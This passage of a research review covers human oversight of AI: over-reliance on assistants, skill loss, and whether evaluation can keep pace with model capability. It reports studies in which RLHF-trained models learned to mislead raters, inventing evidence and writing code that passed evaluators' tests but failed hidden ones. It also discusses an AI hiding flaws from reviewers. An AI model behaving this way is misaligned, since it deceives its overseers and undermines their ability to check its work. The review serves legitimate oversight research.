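Adding the two scores roughly measures how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. If every item were a yes-or-no question, which many were not, the total for people alone would be about 113% when paired with Sonnet and 114% when paired with Gemini. It would drop to 104% with candidate answers, barely better than a coin flip, but only to 111% with subtasks. People with subtasks missed more of Gemini's errors than people alone but wrongly contradicted it about half as often, so their disagreement was still some evidence that it had made an error. On this measure, candidate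 answers hurt people's judgment much more than subtasks did, although the two drops in *q*₀ are almost the same.

All these comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study on Prolific and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. Only 11 people rated the robot tasks without help, and 43 rated them with subtasks. The items were the same in every condition, so harder questions can't explain the drop.

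An item counts as "wrong" if the model got it wrong when it answered by itself, but the assistant may have given people different advice. On the two factual datasets, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped people. This probably explains some of the 26-point fall in accuracy on one of these datasets when people saw candidate answers.

Small technical choices can also create or hide an effect. At first, the software that read people's answers discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings on cultural questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from people with subtasks, whose interface controlled the format. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions until the researchers fixed the problem.

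### How people came to agree with wrong answers

In one conversation, a user asks an AI which statistic about eating disorders fits their demographic, and the AI picks the one that applies to men. When the user then asks what the AI knows about their gender, it replies that it has no such information. That reply is deceptive, because the AI had just relied on a guess about the user's gender. All three people who judged the reply without assistance recognized the deception. Three others first read Sonnet's candidate answers, including one with an argument that the reply was truthful and another that mentioned the earlier assumption. Two of these three decided that the reply was truthful.

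The right answer was often among the candidates on the screen. When it was, but Sonnet favoured a wrong one, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies, which is worse than picking at random. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so they were probably persuaded by its reasons, which were more convincing for the answer it favoured.

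Subtasks could mislead people even when they appeared to be thinking carefully. In one case, people chose between two replies to a user who was worried about how streaming had changed writing. One reply engaged with the worry, and the other opened with generic reassurance. All three people working alone chose the first, as the user had. Gemini's subtasks were to judge which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and Gemini had already filled in the generic reply as the answer to both. All three people with subtasks chose the generic reply, though they took longer to decide than people working alone.

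Some new mistakes were not copied from the model. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from a puzzle about birth years. Three people using its subtasks started from different facts and each named a different wrong director. One of them had seen the right name but reasoned that it was wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that a model's help improved people's accuracy more when the model was right. Participants saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions where the model's confidence was low. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% overall. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

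In the earlier study, unlike the later one, assistance didn't make people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This is probably because their accuracy was already low, as people working alone got nearly three quarters of these questions wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tried subtasks. These did not help more on items the model got right, but they failed completely at detecting deception. When asked to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model explain how each subtask related to the question, but people given subtasks still corrected fewer of the model's errors than people working alone.

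### Keeping the judgements separate

One way to avoid over-reliance is to let people and the model answer separately, then choose between their answers. For example, a developer can accept the model's answer when its confidence is high and ask people when it isn't. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to when it is wrong.

Using people's answers where the AI was unsure improved accuracy in a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, while people, by majority vote, were right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people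 were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it did well on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. Shi and colleagues tested many such rules on new items, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group, and found almost no benefit. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model, whichever was more accurate.

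Models were too often confident when they were wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts for 39 errors that people would have corrected. A rule that trusts confident answers will never send those tasks to a person. Collecting people's answers separately preserves their corrections, but the developer still has to find them.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

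Jain and colleagues also tested whether an assistant could help people check the sentences the AI was unsure about. The AI fact-checker produced search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers showed different parts of this output to nine groups of people, while a tenth group worked without assistance. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody took part in more than one.

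Only one version clearly improved overall accuracy. It showed people the search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, and they were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone. When the AI's verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

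Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. The gains and losses cancelled out. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance, while showing the verdict alone did not clearly reduce accuracy when the AI was wrong. People relied too much on the AI even though the researchers had warned them in several places that its information might be misleading.

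The quotations may have worked because the AI can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. If it finds the right web page but misreads it, a person who sees only the page can still read it correctly, while someone who sees the misreading first has to notice the mistake and overrule it.

| Study | What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
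| Shi and colleagues | Up to three candidate answers with reasons | Rose from 76% to 84% | Fell from 37% to 21% |
| Shi and colleagues | Subtasks, many already filled in | Rose from 78% to 89% | Fell from 36% to 22% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two candidate answers with reasons | Rose by 17 points | No significant change |
| Jain and colleagues | Evidence, reasoning and a verdict | Rose from 71% to 86% | Fell significantly |
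| Jain and colleagues | Evidence only | Rose from 71% to 79% | No significant change |

In a follow-up, the researchers combined the AI's confident answers with the votes of people who had seen only the evidence, and reached 91.3%. They compare this with the 89.3% from unassisted people, but the comparison favours the assistant because many people in the follow-up had practised in the earlier rounds. When practised people later worked without help, the combination reached 90.3%, so practice could account for about half of the gain.

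### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

People who can search for evidence themselves may still look for reasons to agree with the model. *Confirmation bias* is named after this tendency to favour information that supports what we already believe. In its second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

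The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people who accepted them all without doing any research would have done about as well. The list may have failed because too few of its questions were useful. Experts thought that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. This was still true in a second round, where they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The research had some value, because their confidence grew less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. But people may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one of the many true claims in a long, mostly correct explanation, while missing the false one.

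A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI output, and were also right 73% of the time. But they couldn't have copied GPT-4's mistakes, so their answers would probably have been more useful for finding those mistakes. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Another two scored only 50% and 58%. With so few people this is weak evidence, but choosing the right evaluators may matter more than giving them an assistant.

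### Training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

The assistants in these experiments hadn't been trained to win over the participants. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues examined what happens when training rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. They trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

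For questions about long texts, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the text in front of them and the model arguing for one answer. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests and run it. RLHF made people approve of the models' output more often, but barely changed how often it was correct. People also accepted wrong output much more often:

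| Task and training reward | Wrong output accepted before RLHF | Wrong output accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Text questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the reward was based on ratings of similar answers, people ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed randomly between the two options. Ratings like these would push further training in the wrong direction.

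People spent as much time on answers from after RLHF as on those from before it, so they hadn't become careless. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The models' programs also became harder to read, so people had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before RLHF was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set and failed the evaluator's first test.

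The flawed reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were correct, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The programming result is more artificial than the others, because the reward was based on whether a program passed the two simplest tests rather than on human ratings. This imitated how students judged programs in a pilot study.

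This experiment is old, and its models were tiny by current standards. The raters had little time, and the study didn't compare raters of different skill. A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but in a shopping task it also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading but technically true statements. This supports the idea that answers can win approval without being honest, but the paper measured what the model wrote, not how often it fooled anyone.

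The result suggests that the evaluation ceiling can fall, rather than staying fixed while tasks get harder. The tasks didn't get harder and the models hardly got better at them, yet people judged the answers less accurately. An AI assistant trained on its users' approval could similarly learn to give advice that people accept whether or not it is right.

### Would better interfaces or trained raters help?

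Most of the raters in these studies were members of the public with no special training, and the researchers tried only a few of the many possible interfaces, so the results don't show that AI help always makes people less independent. Xu and colleagues say that the results could be very different with experts, especially on questions that need specialist knowledge.

Some designs make people less likely to repeat the model's errors. Showing evidence without a verdict preserved people's corrections in the fact-checking study, and reading arguments for both answers helped people in the first *Confirmation bias* study when the model was wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice, which earlier research found reduces over-reliance. Recording those judgements would also let a developer see which corrections people abandoned after seeing the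 advice.

The findings on training are mixed. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters after more practice, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. On sentences the AI was unsure about, seeing the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate overall. Practice had improved their own judgement but hadn't taught them when to ignore the AI, and because they were now more accurate alone, deferring to it could do more harm. However, they had practised checking facts, and a course in spotting the assistant's typical mistakes might work better.

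The evidence-only design also needs a harder test, because it succeeded on sentences where the AI was unsure and its searches had probably found material on both sides. When an AI is confident and wrong, the quotations it selects are more likely to support the same mistake. An assistant could also deliberately mislead people without stating a verdict, by choosing accurate quotations and leaving out the one that contradicts them. Jain and colleagues' software guaranteed that each quotation came from the web page, but that check can't detect what the assistant left out.

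## Whether people keep the ability when the assistance is removed

The studies in the last two sections mostly measured people's judgement while they had a model's help. People who perform better with a tool may have learned, stayed at the same level of skill, or lost the skill needed to notice when the tool is wrong. Finding out which requires testing them without the tool.

Ideally, everyone takes such a test before and after a period in which a random half have access to AI. The effect of access on unaided ability is

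effect = (after − before, with access) − (after − before, without access).

Suppose people with access to AI during practice improve from 50% to 60% on a test taken without it, while people who practise without AI improve from 50% to 70%. Both groups learned, but access to AI reduced the gain by ten percentage points. A study that followed only the AI users would find a ten-point gain.

### School mathematics

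*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics without AI, some with a plain GPT-4 chatbot that would answer anything, and some with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving solutions. All of them later took an exam without AI.

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. Many had apparently used the chatbot as a "crutch", copying its answers to get through the exercises. Compared with students without AI, those with the tutor version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam.

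The hints therefore prevented the harm but did not clearly improve what students could do alone. Both chatbots would have looked very successful if judged only by practice scores.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied skills people need to check AI-written code. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

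The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). They weren't significantly faster on average, because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on finding bugs. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them by themselves, which was probably good practice.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

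| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |

These scores average about 51%, so the programmers without AI must have averaged around 66%. People who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the group without AI. Asking for explanations seems to have prevented the loss, but only the two people in the last row scored far above that group. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have already been more curious or capable.

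The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the gap lasted. Unaided ability is also hard to measure now. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to a platform that let them record screens.

### Trials that found gains

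Other randomised trials have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and about 70% of them did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a surprise test a week later, the lead was 3.9 points.

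That second result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students with access also broke the rules of the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. But nobody broke the rules in the second session, and students who had earlier had access also wrote somewhat better essays in that session, without AI, than those who hadn't.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning, and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The experiments differ a great deal, since some tested specially designed tutors and some compared AI with other good teaching, so the average is weak evidence about any particular chatbot.

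The largest recent trial, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 2,383 students to spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. The tutors taught material for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. On new questions answered without help straight after the lesson, students with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than students who watched the videos. The difference between AI and human tutors was only 0.6 points, although on verbal questions alone the results were too uncertain to call the two equal. Because the video group didn't study during the hour, the trial doesn't show that an AI tutor is better than a textbook.

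Smaller trials also show that AI can teach. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils at UK schools learned at least as much from Google's LearnLM as from human tutors, though a human tutor checked each of its messages before the pupil saw it. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that an AI platform improved pupils' written answers in science, but many pupils dropped out, the follow-up was short, and the platform's owner paid for the evaluation. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with only 12 trainee radiologists. Those who learned to read ultrasound images with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

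In three randomised experiments, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used AI for mathematics or reading gave up sooner and did worse once it was removed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both study time and learning. This second study is observational and relies on comparing problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with problems that aren't, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

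### What seems to make the difference

The best-supported explanation for these conflicting results is that they depend on whether the AI gives people answers or helps them work things out. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI, for example by withholding answers or requiring learners to take notes. In four of the six, learners steered towards doing the work themselves scored higher on later tests.

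Their own experiment fits this pattern only loosely. Students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays than students without access, but wrote slightly worse ones a week later. Only about seven students used AI purely in this way, though. Students who used it for explanations kept most of their lead on the tests.

Trying a problem first, or at least having to recall something from memory, also seems to help people keep the ability. In Akgun and Toker's *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026), undergraduates attempted problems with AI support before a lesson. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different ways of studying over seven weeks. Those who regularly practised recalling the material did better at the end than those who decided for themselves how to study with AI. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested an assistant that steers students towards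 asking for targeted help while they solve a problem. Retention scores rose by an average of 1.9 points for students who used it, compared with 0.3 for students with an ordinary assistant. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would have pasted in the code and pasted back the response.

Learners also need feedback that is fast and correct. In *StudentBench*, quicker replies went with more practice on mathematical questions, and more correct practice went with larger gains, although these are only correlations. Some tutors were more reliable than others. Students disputed about 11% of the answers one small model gave to its own mathematics exercises. Some of those students were surely mistaken, but a beginner has no way of knowing that an answer is wrong, and learns the mistake by accepting it.

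People who already know a subject may be better at getting useful help. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two randomised trials in school physics, in which strong students gained more when they could ask for help as they wished, and weaker students gained more when the system recommended what to study. The results were similar in a trial with patent lawyers, which Autor registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* to test whether an AI drafting tool speeds up learning at different levels of expertise. According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers later did better when working without the tool, but junior lawyers did not.

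Incentives also differed between the experiments, and this may matter as much as the software. Contractor and Reyes told students that they would have to demonstrate what they had learned, and rewarded correct test answers with lottery tickets. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked people to finish as fast as they could. In the experiments on persistence, the instructions for the fractions task said that pay didn't depend on correct answers. People who expect an unaided test have more reason to learn from an assistant, and less reason to let it do the work, than people who only have to finish. No experiment here varied only the incentive, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

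Competitive programming offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site where nothing stops people from using AI, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a pattern in their records that suggests AI use. Most users improved more slowly the stronger this pattern was, but this wasn't true of those who had qualified for the major student contests, where AI is banned. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, a bigger shift towards the pattern was associated with better results without AI.

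Go professionals, who improved after superhuman programs became available, also have to play tournaments without help. But the Codeforces study's explanation is that contests select people who already use AI to support their practice. If so, an unaided contest shows who has learned, which is useful for choosing evaluators, but it may not make anyone learn more.

### Experts who already have the skill

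The people in these trials were mostly learning something new, whereas an expert who starts using AI has to keep a skill that they now use less. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced,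 with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The patients were slightly younger in the second period, and adenomas are more than twice as common in people over 60, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland had also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed nearly twice as many examinations as before. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

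The results with AI switched on add to the doubt, because doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% from before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looks good in trials partly because it has made doctors worse at working without it. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting change. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the percentages below can be compared within each row but not between the two studies.

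| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. They seemed to keep part of this gain after it was removed, but that part disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start each performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The study found no clear evidence that using AI had changed how well these doctors found polyps alone. It wasn't randomised either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. It can't rule out a modest loss, but a fall as steep as the Polish one would be hard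 to reconcile with its results.

Both studies could be right, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish team guessed that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A temporary loss would fit that guess, because attention should recover faster than lost knowledge. It would still matter for oversight, because someone who works with an AI assistant all week and judges its output independently on Friday is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

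### Where future evaluators come from

The Polish endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years of experience, so they had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI. A hospital staffed by such people could perform well for years even if its trainees were learning very little. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock–formation gap. Data on AI use at work mostly show people using skills they already have, and provide little evidence about whether the next generation is acquiring them. The paper argues that nobody is in a good position to notice if AI is eroding learning on a large scale, but it doesn't claim that this is happening.

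In many professions, people learn to judge work by first doing it badly. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, describes how a junior lawyer drafts a memo, a senior lawyer corrects it heavily, and the junior revises it. If AI writes the draft, the client probably gets the memo sooner, but the junior loses the practice, and in 15 years the firm may have nobody who can tell whether the AI's memo is any good. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) is about a similar disruption in Google Summer of Code, where newcomers to open-source software learn from experienced mentors.

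*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent carries out many steps faster than anyone can review them, so its user starts approving them out of habit. The user gets less practice at the underlying task, and beginners may never learn it. The person in charge is then poorly prepared to step in when something unusual goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

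Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of success, RLHF will favour whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs would then make careful review even less likely. This resembles the over-reliance in the previous section, except that here the evaluators get worse over time. The paper presents this loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet shown the whole of it in practice.

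One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must keep track of. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. These points explain why oversight is difficult, but they are weaker evidence that skills decay permanently, and the Norwegian study suggests that experts' skills may hold up. The case for permanent decay is stronger for beginners, given the results for the students with the plain chatbot and the programmers who delegated.

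Recommendations for keeping the ability include regularly doing the underlying task without AI, recording one's own view before seeing the agent's, and alternating between assisted and unassisted work. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers still catch them. These measures are sensible, but they take time and are mostly untested over the years it takes to train an expert. A junior lawyer's draft used to offset part of the cost of training because the firm could use it. Once AI writes a better draft for almost nothing, the exercise is purely an expense, and a firm can save money by dropping it and hiring experts trained elsewhere.

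The tutoring trials suggest that AI could also make this training cheaper by setting and correcting exercises at any hour. Future evaluators might then learn more from practice designed to teach them, as student pilots do in simulators, and less from routine work. However, the longest follow-up in these trials was seven weeks, and none of them tried to train anyone to expert level.

Professions could start checking now whether new experts are as good as earlier ones. Norway's colonoscopy registry already records how often each endoscopist finds polyps. If hospitals did some examinations without AI, researchers could compare doctors who trained with it to doctors who reached the same stage before AI was introduced.

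## Whether human understanding can keep pace with AI capability

Experts take many years to train, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. AI help can therefore raise the ceiling of human evaluation and still leave human oversight inadequate, if outputs get harder to judge faster than people get better at judging them. The ceiling also has to rise in the fields where people need to judge AI outputs, since better judgement of chess moves doesn't help someone decide whether an economic policy will work.

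### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a single number describes how hard an AI's output is to judge. Today's hardest outputs are exactly at the limit of what people can judge unaided, and the difficulty doubles every six months. People then get help that lets them judge work eight times harder than before. Eight is three doublings, so the outputs overtake them again after 18 months. In general, help that multiplies the limit by *k* lasts for

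*T* × log₂ *k*,

where *T* is the time in which difficulty doubles. Because of the logarithm, large improvements are worth less than they sound. Help that multiplied the limit by 64 instead of eight would last three years, only twice as long.

Human learning makes little difference here unless it is very fast. If people's judgement also doubled every five years, which would be remarkable in any profession, the outputs would overtake it after 20 months instead of 18.

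The result changes if the help improves along with the AI. Suppose that each time difficulty doubles, the factor *k* is multiplied by 2^*a*. The outputs then overtake people after 18/(1 − *a*) months:

| *a* | Growth in *k* each time difficulty doubles | Time until outputs overtake people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3 years |
| 0.9 | 87% | 15 years |
| 1 | 100% | Never |

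How quickly the help improves therefore matters much more than how good it is today. The evidence is thin and mixed. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments on summaries, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their critiques improved even faster, which would put *a* above 1. However, a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight found that every method did worse as the gap in ability widened.

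A lot depends on how much of the judging people still have to do. If a task takes ten hours to judge and AI can take over nine of them, AI can make the evaluator at most ten times as fast, however much it improves. In the model, a tenfold speedup lets evaluators keep pace for 20 months. But the human part doesn't always grow with the task. For example, the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is two lines long, no matter how long a proof might be.

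### Judging is often easier than doing

People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Leike considers this a very general principle. Sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and customers can choose between smartphones without knowing how to build one. He expects the same of AI safety research, so he wants AI to do that research and people to judge it.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that producing something good is harder than judging it because it means searching through a vast number of possibilities instead of examining just one. Anyone with a reliable test could in principle produce a good answer by testing candidates until one passed, so the added difficulty comes from the effort of searching.

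A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible combinations and an eight-digit lock has 100 million, but testing one combination takes only twice as long on the eight-digit lock. If every task were like this, AI could become far better at finding answers and people would still be able to check them.

Some tasks are easier to do than to check. Leike mentions that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours. In both cases, the person who encrypts or signs knows something that the other person has to work out. An AI that deliberately hid a flaw in its code would have the same advantage over a reviewer.

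Other tasks have no reliable test. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good one: only true claims pass it, running it takes far less effort than producing an answer, and it still works when an AI is trained against it. The paper argues that only formal domains such as proofs, running programs and the rules of games have tests like this, and that human raters don't meet the third condition.

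An imperfect test is still useful. In the paper's simulation, choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates on a test whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality gave half the improvement of a perfect test. But the simulation only covered choosing from a fixed range of candidates. The improvement may disappear if a model trains against the test and learns to exploit it, as the Atari agent did.

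Being able to judge an answer also doesn't mean being able to say in advance what a good one is. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this point about language models that write lists of acceptable answers for automatic grading. Checking an answer against a list is a form of judging, but writing the list requires thinking of every acceptable answer, and any that are left out will be marked wrong. People who write marking schemes have the same difficulty. A developer who wants a program to grade millions of answers therefore can't assume the judging will be easy.

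Even plain facts aren't always easier to check than to produce. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that language models were better at checking facts than at producing them, but only at certain levels of exposure to those facts in training. Something similar is true of people. A list of cities will help somebody who half remembers the capital of Australia, but not somebody who has never heard of the country.

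Leike was unsure whether anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good. For hard tasks, he proposes recursive reward modelling, in which assistants trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones, level by level. This could provide the increasing help that the model above requires.

But mistakes can also build up. If judgements at each level are right 90% of the time and one mistake anywhere spoils the result, a chain of five levels is right only 59% of the time. Leike also warned that it is hard to know when to trust an assistant whose work nobody can judge directly, but he thought even one level of assistance would get people very far.

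### Experts who each rule out one answer

Some questions are hard because they cover too many fields for any one person. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to judge AI on such questions. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still say that it isn't heart disease. That rules out one answer, and with enough judgements like this, people can estimate how often an AI is right.

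Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, each belonging to a different field. The researchers pick an expert at random and ask whether the answer lies in that expert's field. Usually it doesn't. They then count how often the AI avoided the answer that the expert ruled out. If this share is *q*, the AI's accuracy is

(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, an AI that avoids the excluded answer 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. You can check this by working backwards. An AI that is right 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time, and a third of its wrong answers, or 10% of all its answers, will happen to match the one the expert excluded.

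These judgements are less informative than full answers, so the method needs more of them. An equally precise estimate takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many, where *A* is the AI's accuracy. This factor is about four for the example above, but 71 for an AI that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options. Yin and colleagues tested almost exactly this case by having an AI sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, and their estimates from excluded answers alone were very noisy. The method worked well on medical abstracts, giving an estimate of 68.8% compared with 70.4% from full answers. Yin and colleagues also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents it found beat hand-designed ones.

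These tests used simulated expert judgements, generated from the known answers, so the results show that the statistical method works but not that real specialists would be reliable.

There is also a limit to how far the method can raise the ceiling. If the experts never made mistakes, you could find the right answer by asking all of them, because exactly one would say yes. The group can therefore already answer every question the method covers. The method saves the effort of bringing everyone together, which is valuable when a question is too broad for one person, but it doesn't help if the question is too difficult for any of the experts.

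The method also works only if the right answer is on the list. Yin and colleagues suggest using it for debugging, with each engineer confirming that a fault isn't in their part of a product. But if the fault comes from how two parts interact, every engineer might truthfully say that their own part works.

### Shorter and better explanations

People can also understand ideas they would never have found, if someone explains them well. A difficult argument often gets much shorter once somebody sees what matters in it, and AI can help shorten it.

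The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. At ten seconds a line, its 17 million lines would take about 47,000 hours to read, or about 24 years of full-time work. The rewritten version has about 76,000 lines and would take about 210 hours, or just over five weeks. In the simple model, this reduction is equivalent to nearly eight doublings.

The proof was probably unusually easy to shorten, though. According to Landymore, Alpöge admitted that he had let it grow too long because he found big numbers funny, and guessed that most of the length was unnecessary. Ten seconds a line is also only enough time to read the proof. Understanding why each step is there would take far longer, even with the short version.

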